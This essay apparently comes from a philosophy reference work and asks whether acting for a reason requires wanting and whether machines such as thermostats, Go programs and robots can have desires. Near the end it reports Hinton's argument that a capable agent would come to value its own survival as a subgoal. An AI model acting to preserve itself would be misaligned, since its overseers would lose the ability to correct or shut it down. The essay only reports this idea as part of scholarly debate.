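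Humeans can fairly reply that the radio man may not have a desire at all. He takes no pleasure in the prospect of a radio being on, his thoughts do not return to it, and he would not miss it if he were cured. People who want things usually show at least some of these signs. But Humeans who reply this way must give up the idea that a disposition of Smith's kind is enough for a desire.

Quinn's case of the radio man shows at most that one sort of want is not sufficient for acting for a reason. This is compatible with the wanting condition, which says that a want is necessary. To refute the condition, we would need to show that an evaluation can move someone without a want, which Smith denied and Scanlon affirmed.

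An engineer could easily build a robot that turns on radios. It would need a microphone, an arm, and a rule that sends the arm to the switch whenever the microphone picks up silence. If Quinn is right, this robot would have no reason to turn the radios on, however persistently it did so.

### Reasons for wanting

Even when an agent has a want, it is not normally her reason for acting, as Alvarez (2008) argues in *Reasons, Desires and Intentional Actions*. Suppose someone sells her car to save money. Saving money, not her wanting to sell the car, counts in favour of selling it. It is her reason both for selling the car and for wanting to sell it.

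Alvarez points out that people who explain an action by saying "because I wanted to" can mean several things. They may be telling the questioner to mind their own business. A man who returns stolen property "because he wanted to" may mean that nobody forced him, or that he saw a point in returning it for its own sake, or that he just felt an impulse to do it. In the last case, Alvarez says, his impulse is the reason why he did it, but he did not do it for a reason.

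This is awkward for one half of the old account, on which an agent can act for a reason simply because it wants to do what it does. The woman in the earlier example opened the window because she liked the swing of the old frame. Alvarez would allow that she acted for a reason, since she expected to enjoy it. But on Alvarez's view, someone who opened a window on impulse would be doing what they wanted, but not acting for a reason.

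Alvarez considers a harder case. At a lecture, you notice a loose thread on the jacket of the person in front and want to remove it. You decide not to, but the want becomes so distracting that you conclude you won't be able to follow the lecture until you remove the thread. Alvarez denies that the want is your reason even here, where it seems to be. A distinction from Archer's *The Rational Significance of Desire* (2013) helps explain the case. If it looks to you as though it is raining, your experience gives you a reason to believe that it is, by putting you in touch with the rain. If it looks to you as though there is a pink elephant in the corner, having this experience is a reason to go to a hospital, as heavy bleeding would be. The want to remove the thread is like the experience of the elephant. It is a nuisance, so you have a reason to get rid of it, but it doesn't show you anything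 good about removing threads.

Philosophers dispute whether a want can ever work like the experience of rain. Archer argues that wants help us choose between options, but that we have good grounds for thinking they are rationally no better than a coin flip.

### A weak sense and a strong sense of "want"

Most of us at some time "want" to go to the dentist. Alvarez calls this the weak sense of wanting, in which we can want something we find unappealing or even repugnant. In the strong sense, wanting goes with preference and pleasure, and contrasts with duty or necessity. The condition that acting for a reason requires a want means something quite different depending on which sense we use.

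In the weak sense, it is hard to see how the condition could be false. If somebody kept an appointment for a reason, we will say that she wanted to keep it, whatever else was going on in her mind. But we say this because she acted for a reason, so the want can't be a separate requirement she had to meet first. Hull (2023), in *The Detoxification of Desire*, accepts as a conceptual truth that desire lies behind all motivation, but denies that this makes the claim trivial. Physicists call whatever changes an object's motion a force, even when they do not yet know what it is. Hull suggests that "desire" similarly covers whatever moves an agent, and that the concept identifies what we have to explain.

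The comparison helps only up to a point, because physicists can often measure a force independently of the motion it explains, for instance by compressing a spring. If the action is our only evidence of a want, then "she acted because she wanted to" has no more content than "something moved her". The weak sense would therefore be useless for deciding whether a machine acts for reasons. We would have to settle that on other grounds before we could say that the machine wanted to do what it did.

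In the strong sense, the condition is a real restriction, but it seems to be false. The dentist's patient can still meet it, since she may dread the visit but strongly want to keep her teeth and believe that the visit will help her keep them. A better counterexample is a man who finds a wallet full of cash, would love to keep it, and grudgingly returns it because it belongs to someone else. He takes no pleasure in the owner's relief or in his own honesty. He has acted for a reason, but there may be nothing he wanted, in the strong sense, that he thought he would get by returning the wallet.

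A Humean could insist that he must have wanted to avoid guilt. Sometimes that would be true, but insisting on it in every case assumes what the argument was supposed to show. A more promising approach is to find a meaning of "want" that requires more than having acted but less than a warm feeling about the result. Smith's causal account was an attempt at this. Whether another attempt does better depends on what a desire is.

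### Whether a desire could be a belief

Medieval philosophers held that we want things under the guise of the good, meaning that we see something good in whatever we want, though it may not really be good. Milton's Satan says "Evil be thou my good". Anscombe, whose treatment of the case Alvarez discusses, thought that we could understand Satan only if he could tell us what was good about evil. Satan might answer that he despises goodness as slavish.

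If wanting always involves seeing something good in what we want, perhaps wanting is just a kind of belief. Alex Gregory argues in *Desire as Belief* (2021) that to desire to do something is to believe that you have a normative reason to do it. Gregory also holds that rationality favours an action to the extent that you believe you have reason to do it. Together, these claims explain why it generally makes sense to do what we want, without giving desires any special power that beliefs lack.

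The wanting condition would still be true on this view, because an agent who acted for a reason would believe it had one, and would therefore have a desire. But the belief-desire model would lose its central contrast between belief and desire. A machine that had beliefs about its reasons would have everything it needed to want something.

Shaw (2021), in *Desire and What It's Rational to Do*, raises a problem about desires that outlast the belief that there is a reason to satisfy them. Tom loves chocolate and wants a slice of cake. The sponge looks dry, but the chocolate coating looks lavish. A scientist then alters him so that chocolate will cause him pain and cancel any pleasure. Tom believes the scientist and concludes that the coating, which had been the cake's only attraction, now counts against eating it. But when he looks at the chocolate, he still feels inclined to eat the cake. He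 seems to want it without believing he has any reason to eat it.

Gregory discusses a similar case, in which a heroin addict believes she has no reason to take the drug, and replies that a state so insensitive to reasons is a compulsion, not a desire. Shaw thinks it would be special pleading to say this about Tom, who isn't addicted to anything and has only an ordinary appetite. Another possible reply is that Tom still believes, at some level, that he has a reason to eat the cake. Gregory points out that beliefs can be stubborn too. A person may sincerely say that women and men are intellectual equals and still act as if they were not.

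If so, Tom has inconsistent beliefs and is to that extent irrational, which seems harsh. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after we have measured them, and nobody is irrational for seeing them that way. Some philosophers therefore compare desire to perception. On their view, the cake appears to Tom to be worth eating, but he need not believe that it is. McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, argues that Gregory's view overestimates how far desires respond to evidence, and that the comparison with perception does better.

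Shaw's other objection applies to both views. A small child, Uma, wants the ice cream at a restaurant, and her wanting it makes it reasonable for her to choose it. She is too young to have thoughts about what justifies what. If wanting is believing that one has a reason, or having something appear to be a reason, then either Uma doesn't want the ice cream or her desire lacks the power to justify her choice that an adult's would have. A defender could say that Uma has a simple grasp of things counting in favour of other things. But if she does, it is hard to be sure that O'Brien's cat, stalking its pigeon, has nothing like it. Shaw suggests that basic desires attune us to reasons because that is their biological function. A machine could not have desires of that kind unless something other than biology can give them that function.

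### Lewis's objection

David Lewis argued, in "Desire as Belief" (1988) and a sequel in 1996, that one precise form of the view is inconsistent with decision theory. Suppose that goodness is all or nothing, so that a good result is worth 1 and any other result 0. The view can then be stated as an equation: how desirable the person finds opening the window equals her probability that opening it would be good. A will stand for "she opens the window" and G for "opening it would be good".

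1. Suppose that the desirability of A always equals P(G), whatever the person has learned.
2. The desirability of A is its expected value. Learning that A is true doesn't change it, because the calculation already ignores every case in which A is false.
3. After she learns A, her probability for G is P(G | A), the probability of G given A. By step 1, that must now equal the desirability of A, which has not changed. So P(G) = P(G | A), and learning A must make no difference to the probability of G.
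4. By step 1 again, this must remain true after she learns anything else, including "A or G".
5. Learning "A or G" rules out only the cases in which neither is true. This raises P(G) but leaves P(G | A) as it was.
6. So the two are no longer equal, and the equation fails.

An example with numbers makes step 5 easier to see. Suppose the person thinks there is a 0.5 probability that she will open the window (A) and a 0.4 probability that opening it would be good (G), whether or not she opens it. A reliable friend then tells her that at least one of A and G is true, but not which.

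| Case | Before | After learning "A or G" |
|---|---|---|
| She opens it, and opening it is good | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| She opens it, and opening it is not good | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| She leaves it shut, and opening it would be good | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| She leaves it shut, and opening it would not be good | 0.3 | 0 |

Hearing from the friend raises P(G) from 0.4 to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. But among the cases in which she opens the window, the odds of good to not good are still 2 to 3, so P(G | A) and the desirability of opening it are both still 0.4. The news has made her more confident that opening the window would be good without making it any more desirable to her. The same happens whenever she learns "A or G", unless she was already certain of it or gave G no chance at all.

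Huw Price replied in 1989 that the equation should have used P(G | A) from the start. How much the person wants to open the window would then depend on how likely opening it is to be good, given that she opens it. This version still holds after the friend's news. But Humeans can accept it, since they can let G stand for whichever outcomes the person happens to want, so it doesn't show that beliefs function as desires.

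Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek (1997) pointed out that step 2 depends on a decision theory in which we judge an act by what we should expect on learning that it has been done. In causal decision theory, we judge an act by what it would bring about, and learning A can then change how desirable A is. Hájek and Philip Pettit later suggested that "good" may work somewhat like "here", picking out something different when the thinker's state of mind changes. If so, "opening it would be good" may express different propositions before and after the friend speaks, whereas Lewis's calculation requires them to be the same.

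Gregory's view does not obviously imply the equation. If a person is certain that she has a slight reason to open the window, she assigns probability 1 to having a reason, but she should want only slightly to open it. The strength of a want seems to vary with how strong she believes the reason is, not with how confident she is that there is one. Lewis's argument is valid and rules out a simple and attractive equation, but it leaves open the view that a judgement about reasons can move someone to act.

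### Machines that judge but do not want

If such a judgement can be enough, the first step of the argument about machines fails, and we can no longer conclude that a rational agent must be able to want. A machine with no desires could be a rational agent if it could judge that something counted in favour of an act, and act on that judgement.

Some researchers think we should try to build machines of roughly this kind. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, criticise what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the standard model, on which engineers specify an objective and the machine finds efficient ways to reach it. Like King Midas, we may get exactly what we specified and regret it. Russell proposes instead that machines remain uncertain about what humans want and try to find out. Wright and Sparks think this is an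 improvement, but point out that humans can want pointless or bad things. They argue that a machine should respond to normative reasons for adopting one end rather than another, and that a machine that pursued pointless ends with great sophistication would not really be intelligent. They do not claim that machines could have the kind of freedom Kant thought morality required.

Their proposal says what a machine ought to be able to do, and leaves open how it could do it. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) offers part of a design, using a logic of reasons that John Horty developed. The system has a set of facts, a set of default rules, and an ordering that gives some rules priority over others. Each default rule leads from a premise to a conclusion. We could give the window robot these two:

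- If the room is hot, open the window.
- If there is smoke outside, keep the window shut.

A rule is "triggered" when its premise follows from the facts together with the conclusions of any rules the robot has already adopted. On a hot day with a fire nearby, both rules are triggered, and they conflict. If the smoke rule has the higher priority, it defeats the other, and the robot concludes that it should keep the window shut. If someone puts out the fire, only the heat rule is triggered, and the robot concludes that it should open the window.

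Nothing in this design looks like a desire in the strong sense. In the weak sense, the robot wants the window shut as soon as we agree that it is acting for a reason. That depends on whether it takes the smoke to count against opening the window. It represents the smoke, links the smoke to keeping the window shut, and can let one consideration outweigh another. Quinn would presumably object that a rule connecting smoke with shutting the window might be no more than the radio man's disposition with a priority number attached. To answer him, we would need to show that the robot could ask whether smoke really was a reason, and revise the rule if it was not. Learning new rules from examples would be a step in that direction, but it may not be enough, since a thermostat that adjusted its own settings would also be learning.

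*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that systems built to optimise can be evaluated against norms but can't be governed by them. Its requirements for a real agent apply equally to biological and artificial systems, so it objects to a type of design and not to machines as such. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) makes a narrower point about methods for explaining what opaque models do. It argues that to explain a decision by its reasons, we must assume that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs, and that opaque models don't meet this condition. The window robot would come closer to meeting it, because we could read its rules and see which of them had defeated the other. But a list of rules shows that the robot has concerns only if following a rule is a way of being concerned about something.

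Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that machines cannot act for reasons, whichever theory of reasons we prefer. On the belief-desire model, acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, and on another view it requires taking something as a reason. They held that machines have no beliefs or desires and cannot take anything as a reason. Their argument was directed against autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human operator. They claimed that soldiers must act for the right reasons when deciding whether someone lives or dies, and that such a weapon would not act for any reason.

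*The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) quotes at length a passage that compares an autonomous weapon to a sociopathic soldier. The soldier obeys the laws of war and kills only legitimate targets, but the harm he does to people means nothing to him. Perhaps he joined the army because he loves following orders. Most people would be uneasy about sending him to fight. But he does act for reasons, since he wants to follow orders and knows how. He is insensitive only to moral reasons. Our unease about him may show that moral reasons matter in war, but it does not help to show that a machine has no reasons of any kind.

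Much of the response to the objection has been about war. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, concede that a weapon that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) concludes that such a weapon might be morally preferable to ordinary troops, who will probably act for the right reasons but may not. Dombrovszki replies that political and military leaders are the ones who need right intentions, and that armies would want a machine without moral feelings. None of these replies depends on a machine acting for reasons.

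Skerker and colleagues think a machine would lack beliefs and desires because these states probably require phenomenal consciousness, meaning there is something it is like to be in them. Semler (2025) disagrees in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, arguing that someone can believe Switzerland is a country without any accompanying experience. Semler's example of a desire is Thea, who wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard. There need be nothing it is like for her to want it. The example shows that a particular desire can lack feeling, but not that a being without feelings could have desires, since Thea is conscious and may want the marker because of other things she does have feelings about.

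The other half of Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's argument seems weaker. If taking something as a reason is a belief-like attitude, as Scanlon's account suggests, then a lack of desires could not by itself prevent a machine that could have beliefs from doing it. A critic would have to point to some other defect, and might say that the machine lacks the concept of a reason, or that its judgements don't affect what it does. *Against Coercion* (2026) sets a low bar here, requiring only that a system be able, in at least some situation, to recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and act accordingly. It suggests that current language models arguably show some of this responsiveness. It also observes that a language model can produce a deep analysis of what to do and remain entirely passive, which is what a Humean would expect from a thinker that judged but did not want. Scanlon could answer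 that such a system had only produced text about reasons, because a judgement about reasons would at least sometimes affect what the system did.

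## What wanting is, and what each theory asks of a machine

The claim that a machine can't act for a reason because it can't want anything depends on what a want is. Wanting usually affects action, pleasure, attention and judgement, and many of the theories that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys treat one of these effects as essential. Which one seldom matters for people, because the effects mostly occur together. The theories disagree about machines because a machine can have some of the effects without the others.

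Three machines, none of them alive, will serve as test cases. One is a thermostat, in which a metal strip bends as it warms and closes a switch that turns on the cooling. Another is a program for the board game Go, such as DeepMind's AlphaGo, which searches through possible continuations and chooses the move that looks most likely to win. The last is an improved window robot that plans. It predicts how each possible action would change the room's temperature, does whatever it predicts will work best, tries a second window if the first one sticks, and returns to its charger when its battery runs low.

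### A disposition to act

The most widely held theory is that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that bring it about. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, call this the main dogma about desire, since philosophers often presuppose it and rarely defend it in detail. The simplest form of the theory counts too many things as wants. For example, a woman with a stutter is disposed to act in a way that makes her stutter, but she may not want to stutter.

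Robert Stalnaker and Michael Smith avoid this problem by bringing in belief. On Stalnaker's 1984 version, a person wants something if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if her beliefs were true. Someone who wants a mango is disposed to look in the fridge, go to the shop or ask a friend, depending on which she thinks will get her one. The woman with the stutter isn't disposed to do whatever she believes would make her stutter, so she doesn't count as wanting to stutter.

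A good argument for this theory is that it fits how we would judge aliens. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) imagines an advanced alien species making contact with us. We could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs without being sure whether they were conscious, and the same seems true of desires. If so, wanting seems to depend on what a creature is disposed to do, not on how it feels.

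In Dennis Stampe's counterexample, a tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make her double fault, and the thought makes her so nervous that she becomes disposed to serve that way. She is disposed to do what she believes will produce a double fault, but she doesn't want one. As with the climber on the rope, a state of mind causes the behaviour in the wrong way. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau proposed instead that a desire is a state whose function is to produce actions. This deals with the tennis player, because causing double faults is not the function of a belief about them. But the proposal requires an account of where functions come from. Evolution can supply them for animals, but philosophers dispute whether a designer can supply the right kind for a machine.

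The theory may also be too strict. People seem to want things that no action of theirs could bring about, such as never having been born, or a committee deciding in their favour regardless of what they do. Defenders can reasonably call these wishes instead of desires, although the person waiting for the committee may feel just as she would if she could affect its decision.

The thermostat fits Stalnaker's wording surprisingly well. If we hold a candle under it in a cold room, it turns on the cooling and makes the room colder. If its reading had been true, the cooling would have brought the room back to the right temperature. So if the bend in the strip counts as a belief that the room is hot, the thermostat acts as though it wants the room cooler. But it has no state that could count as a belief about how to cool the room. If an electrician connected it to a heater by mistake, it would go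 on heating a hot room indefinitely, and no evidence could lead it to stop. Smith's version requires a disposition to do whatever one believes will work, so on that version the thermostat wants nothing.

The Go program fits this theory better, because its choice of move depends on its estimate of where each move would lead. That estimate works much like a belief about means, so on this theory the program wants to win. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that, on such a theory, even a simple learning program could have beliefs if it responded to changes in its surroundings in ways that promoted its goals. The window robot fits even more easily, since it has several ways of cooling a room and chooses between them based on what it predicts. The theory does not require the robot to be alive or to feel anything.

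### Wants as the best explanation of behaviour

In what Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, we predict a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will do what would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He and Davidson held different forms of interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behaviour well.

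One point in favour of this theory is that it matches how we normally find out what other people want. We see the person at the window fan herself, look round the room and reach for the latch, and we conclude that she wants to be cooler without inspecting her brain. A Go player who knows nothing about programming can likewise predict that the program will answer a serious threat to its stones, because it would lose the game without them. An engineer would need far longer to reach the same prediction by working through the program's arithmetic.

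One objection is that we could then attribute wants to almost everything. We can predict that a thermostat will turn on the cooling by saying that it wants the room at twenty degrees and believes the room is warmer. Dennett's reply, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report it, is that attributing beliefs and desires must let us explain the thing better than we could by treating it as a physical system or an artefact. Once we know that somebody built the thermostat to close a switch at twenty degrees, we gain nothing by adding that it wants a cool room. We do gain something with the Go program, because even its designers can't foresee its moves from its design without running it, but they can predict that it will usually find a good move.

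This reply makes wants depend on a comparison between explanations, and it isn't clear whose comparison counts. A child who knows no engineering may predict the thermostat best by thinking of it as wanting something. A being that could calculate the path of every particle could predict what people do without mentioning wants. Dennett answered that such a being would still miss a real pattern. It might foresee every movement of the person's hand towards the latch, yet not notice that the person could have got the same thing by turning on a fan. The answer applies equally to any machine that can reach one result by many routes.

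A robot that a hidden operator steers by radio raises a different difficulty. We could predict it very well by attributing wants to it, but the wants would be the operator's. William Child distinguishes "pure" interpretationism, on which being interpretable is enough for having beliefs, from a "supplemented" kind that adds background conditions. An interpretationist could add the condition that the behaviour must originate inside the system. That is sensible, but we would then have to look inside the machine, and one attraction of the view was that we didn't need to. The window robot has no hidden operator, so it meets the interpretationist's test with or without this condition.

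### Seeming good

In *Intention*, Anscombe imagines somebody who says "I want a saucer of mud". When asked what it is for, he says it isn't for anything and he just wants it. Anscombe thought we would keep trying to find out what he saw in it. The mud might be a symbol of something, or he might want something to call his own. If he rejected every suggestion of this kind, we would not understand what he meant by saying he wanted it.

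Stalnaker's theory can count this man as wanting mud, since he may be disposed to fetch it by whatever means he thinks will work. Philosophers who find him baffling return to the idea that we want things under the guise of the good. Sergio Tenenbaum and others hold that to desire something is for it to appear good. Stampe argues for this view from what we can consistently say. I can sensibly say that something is good but doesn't seem good to me, as a tired person might say of exercise, but it makes much less sense to say that I want something although it doesn't seem good in any way. Graham Oddie, who defends a similar theory, thinks that perceiving goodness is more like recognising Mikhail Gorbachev, which takes a good deal of mental sophistication, than like seeing white light.

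That sophistication makes the difficulty about Uma and her ice cream worse for animals. Rats seem to want to get away from cats, but it is doubtful that anything appears good to a rat the way a face can look like Gorbachev's to a person.

Some people have very odd desires, such as to count blades of grass. Bruckner (2016), in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, argues that satisfying such a desire can make someone's life go better, provided she can describe what she wants in a way that lets others see its appeal. Anscombe asked something similar of the man with the mud. But a woman who happily counted grass every afternoon and couldn't say why would seem to want it no less than one who could. A defender of the theory should probably require only that the counting seem good to her, not that she be able to say how.

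Programmers say that the Go program "evaluates" positions and assigns each a "value", which is an estimate of how likely the position is to lead to a win. The program doesn't rate winning itself, and in that respect it resembles the man who just wants mud. The same is true of the window robot if its target temperature is merely a number. The robot would come closer to wanting, on this theory, if it could represent a cool room as good for the people in it and left the windows alone when everyone had gone home. The theory doesn't require the robot to be alive, but its supporters would have to explain what it is for something to appear good to a machine. Nothing in a thermostat could count as something appearing good to it.

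### Pleasure and displeasure

On the feeling-based theory, to want something is to be disposed to be pleased when it seems to be so and displeased when it seems not to be. Galen Strawson, who defends the theory, imagines creatures called Weather Watchers, who are rooted to the ground and cannot act. They are delighted when the sun comes out and miserable when it rains. They seem to want sunshine, even though they aren't disposed to act.

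The theory provides a short argument against wanting machines.

1. Nothing can want anything unless it is disposed to feel pleasure and displeasure.
2. Machines cannot feel pleasure or displeasure.
3. So machines want nothing.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, consider this argument as it applies to ChatGPT and similar systems, and give three replies. The first is that people can want things without pleasure. In their example, Josh wants to run another 50-kilometre race, but takes no pleasure when it seems to him that he has done so. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also think we can conceive of an agent that wants to do its duty but gets no pleasure from it. These cases count against the theory as a definition of all desire. But like Semler's example of Thea and her marker, they don't show that a being without any feelings could want things.

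In their next reply, Cappelen and Dever treat pleasure and displeasure as states that motivate. They suggest that in people, a desire leads to pleasure or displeasure, which then leads to action. On their account, only the link between desire and action matters, and a machine's desires may lead to action in some other way. This reply would satisfy someone who cared about pleasure only because of its effects. But Strawson cares about pleasure because he thinks it is conscious, and his Weather Watchers have pleasures that lead to no action.

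The remaining reply turns the argument around. If wanting requires pleasure, and we have good evidence that a machine wants things, then we have evidence that it feels pleasure. The logic is sound, since anyone who accepts that wanting requires pleasure must either deny that the machine wants things or accept that it feels pleasure. But the reply is only as strong as the independent evidence that the machine wants things. That evidence is the machine's behaviour, including what it says, and the sceptic thinks a machine without feelings could behave the same way.

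The second step of the argument may also be weaker than it looks because emotions and other positive or negative states may not have to be conscious, as Mogensen (2024) argues in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*. A driver who has lost control of her car may be so absorbed in steering that she notices how frightened she was only when the car stops and she sees how deeply her fingernails have dug into the wheel. In experiments by Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman, people saw happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly to notice them. The faces didn't change how participants said they felt, but they changed how much of a lemon-lime drink thirsty participants poured and drank. Critics suggest that the participants had conscious feelings that were too slight or too brief to report. Even if the critics are wrong, these reactions were weak and fall far short of showing that a being could have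 strong wants without consciousness.

If Mogensen is right, a machine would need something like emotions, which it might have without being conscious. According to many theories, emotions register changes in the body, such as a racing heart. On those theories, the Go program can't have emotions because it has no body to monitor. The window robot does monitor its battery, but that falls far short of having an emotion. Mogensen also suspects that these theories may be parochial, describing how emotions arise in animals but not what else could have them.

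### Needs and caring

"The wheel wants greasing" is an ordinary, if old-fashioned, thing to say, and nobody who says it thinks wheels have minds. According to Hunter's *Lacking, Needing, and Wanting*, it is literally true, and people want things in the same sense. On this view, to want something is simply to lack something one needs. What a thing needs depends on what it takes to be a good thing of its kind. A good knife is sharp, so a blunt knife wants sharpening. A rose lacks arsenic but doesn't want it, because it doesn't need arsenic to be healthy. There is no such thing as a good pebble, so a pebble, as such, wants nothing.

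One objection is that people want ice cream they don't need, and need exercise they don't want. Hunter replies that everybody needs a little joy at times, which ice cream can provide, and that someone who says she doesn't want to exercise may mean only that she wishes she didn't have to. The reply about exercise seems better than the one about ice cream. A person may want a third scoop that will make her feel ill, and it is hard to find a need that it meets. Hunter could say that she only thinks she wants it, since on this view we can be wrong about our wants, as we can about our vitamin levels. But most people would rather give up the theory than tell her that. Hunter allows that the theory may capture only one use of the word "want".

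The theory has the advantage of separating wanting from knowing what one wants. A woman may be short of protein without realising it. Her want then explains nothing she does on purpose, and it has no special power to motivate her. Once she finds out, she can act on the fact that she needs protein, just as she can act on the fact that it is raining. On this view, a want does not cause action in the way Davidson thought.

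All three machines can want things in Hunter's sense, though not always what we would expect. A thermostat with dirty contacts wants cleaning. It doesn't obviously want the room to be cool, because a good thermostat switches at the right temperature, and it can work perfectly while the room is still hot. A Go program on a slow computer wants a faster one. The window robot wants charging when its battery is low. A machine can therefore satisfy the wanting condition very easily, and the harder question is whether the robot can know that it needs charging and act in the light of that knowledge.

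Margaret Boden also connected wanting with need, but reached the opposite conclusion about computers. In *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2018* (Boden, 2018), she argued that people care about things because they have needs, and accept particular goals only in relation to those needs. Computers, she argued, have no needs, so they have no real goals and cannot care. She concluded that people and AI systems cannot truly collaborate. John Haugeland made a similar complaint in 1979, writing that "computers don't give a damn" (quoted in *AI's Indifferent Intelligence*).

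Boden and Hunter disagree about what a need is. For Hunter, anything that can be a good or bad thing of its kind has needs, including a knife. Boden had in mind the needs of living creatures, and the psychological needs described by personality theorists such as Abraham Maslow. If a robot's battery runs down, someone can charge it a year later and it will carry on as before, but an animal that goes without food for long enough dies. This difference may be part of why hunger matters to the animal, though it would be hard to show that only things with such needs could care.

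In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton argues that an intelligent enough agent that can create subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals we gave it. The window robot, for example, needs a charged battery to open windows. A machine can therefore have needs in one sense, but this doesn't answer Boden, who thought that something could have real goals only because of its needs. The robot needs to survive only because it already has goals. A stronger objection to Boden is that goals don't have to depend on needs. People sometimes pursue projects, such as proving a theorem or restoring an old boat, that have no clear connection with their needs.

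### How a wanting system might be built

Some researchers look for a structure that anything with wants must have. In *Machine wanting*, McShea (2013) starts from the claim that wants are physical things or events, not propositions. He argues that no chain of pure logic can end in a want, so a machine that ran on pure logic would never want anything. On his view, a machine that wants needs a physical structure in which a smaller entity moves within a larger field that contains and directs it. The entity moves partly on its own, so it can stray from its course, but the field still surrounds it and can bring it back.

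A bacterium swimming towards sugar illustrates the idea. It often turns the wrong way, but wherever it goes, the sugar is more concentrated in one direction, so it tends to get back on course. McShea suggests that something similar happens in people, where the want is a neural field and a smaller mechanism inside it produces the behaviour. This fits the familiar fact that a want can persist while behaviour changes. If the person at the window is hot, she still wants cool air as she tries the latch, gives up on it, and looks for a fan.

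The argument from logic is less persuasive than the positive proposal. A computer running a logical program is a physical thing, and it enters a physical state when it reaches a conclusion, so the claim that wants are physical doesn't rule out computers. McShea accepts that a standard computer might simulate behaviour driven by wants, because one process can contain another virtually. But McShea thinks there are reasons to believe that physical containment works better, in which case we might need a new kind of hardware.

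The theory may also include too much. A marble in a bowl moves within a larger field, strays up the side when we push it and returns to the bottom, but it doesn't want to be there. So the structure may be necessary for wanting but not sufficient. The thermostat fits the structure poorly, because what strays and returns is the room's temperature, not something smaller inside the thermostat. The Go program might fit if its search for moves counts as a small process within a larger one that keeps directing it towards a win. The window robot would fit better if one lasting state, such as a signal that rose with the heat, shaped everything it did until the room cooled.

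Dennett came to think that structure mattered more than he had supposed. According to *Desire homuncularism*, he suggested in 2017 that genuine minds need parts that have simpler forms of caring and agency. He was drawing on Terrence Deacon, who traces purpose back to physical processes that keep each other going. In the simplest case, two processes that would each exhaust themselves slow each other down, so both last longer. More complicated purposes can then develop from simple ones. Unlike a rock, which merely resists change, such systems maintain themselves through the activity of their parts.

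One of the two arguments in *Desire homuncularism* for building large desires out of small ones compares a stereotypical company with a club of volunteers. The company still aims at profit if it replaces an employee, but the club's aims change when it gains or loses members, because they come from what the members want. The paper takes minds to be like the club, in that a mind's goals are made up of its parts' goals and not merely served by those parts.

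The other argument is about how firmly a goal is connected with the world. Dennett had argued that a thermostat with several kinds of sensor would represent the room more richly than one with only a metal strip. Goals may differ in the same way. Someone could satisfy a company's profit motive by changing numbers in a spreadsheet, but to fool the club they would have to fool each of its members. A Go program has a very rich model of the game but only a single, thin goal, and the same may be true of current language models. The paper borrows Keith Frankish's phrase for such systems, "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt" ("conative" means having to do with wanting).

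The club is a persuasive example partly because its members are people, who already want things. It doesn't show that a mind needs parts that care, rather than many separate goals that are hard to satisfy all at once. Human wants aren't so hard to fool either, since a single drug can override many of them. Still, the proposal would explain why people hesitate to say that a Go program cares about winning, however well it plays. It also gives engineers something to aim for, because it allows that a machine could have the right organisation without being alive. The window robot as described doesn't have that organisation, because its motors and sensors serve its target temperature and nothing suggests that any of them has a stake in the result.

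### Genuine desires and compulsions

Some philosophers think a life goes well to the extent that its owner's desires are satisfied. If they are right and machines have desires, it may be possible to benefit or harm a machine. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue on similar grounds that some existing systems built around language models have wellbeing, whether or not they are conscious. But few philosophers who hold the desire theory think every desire counts.

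Derek Parfit's best-known case against counting every desire involves an addictive drug. Somebody injects you with it, and from then on you wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. You have an ample supply, and the injections give you no pleasure. You satisfy a very strong desire every morning, so if satisfying a desire always made your life better, whoever addicted you would have done you a favour, which is absurd. Quinn's man who turns on radios raises the same problem.

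Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, responds with a distinction much like the one between the weak and strong senses of "want". In the behavioural sense of "desire", we most want whatever we freely choose, while in the other sense we want only what genuinely attracts us. Suppose you and a friend are both longing for the last slice of pizza, and you say you are full so that your friend will take it. You get what you most want in the behavioural sense, but you also give something up for your friend's sake, and we can say so only if we look at what attracted you. Heathwood concludes that only desires that involve genuine attraction matter for wellbeing.

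We can't get the same result by counting only intrinsic desires, because a compulsion can be intrinsic. The man with the radios wants them on for no further purpose. Counting only the desires of conscious beings doesn't work either, because Parfit's addict is conscious and satisfying his compulsion still does him no good. Consciousness might be necessary for a genuine desire, but something else must distinguish genuine desires from compulsions.

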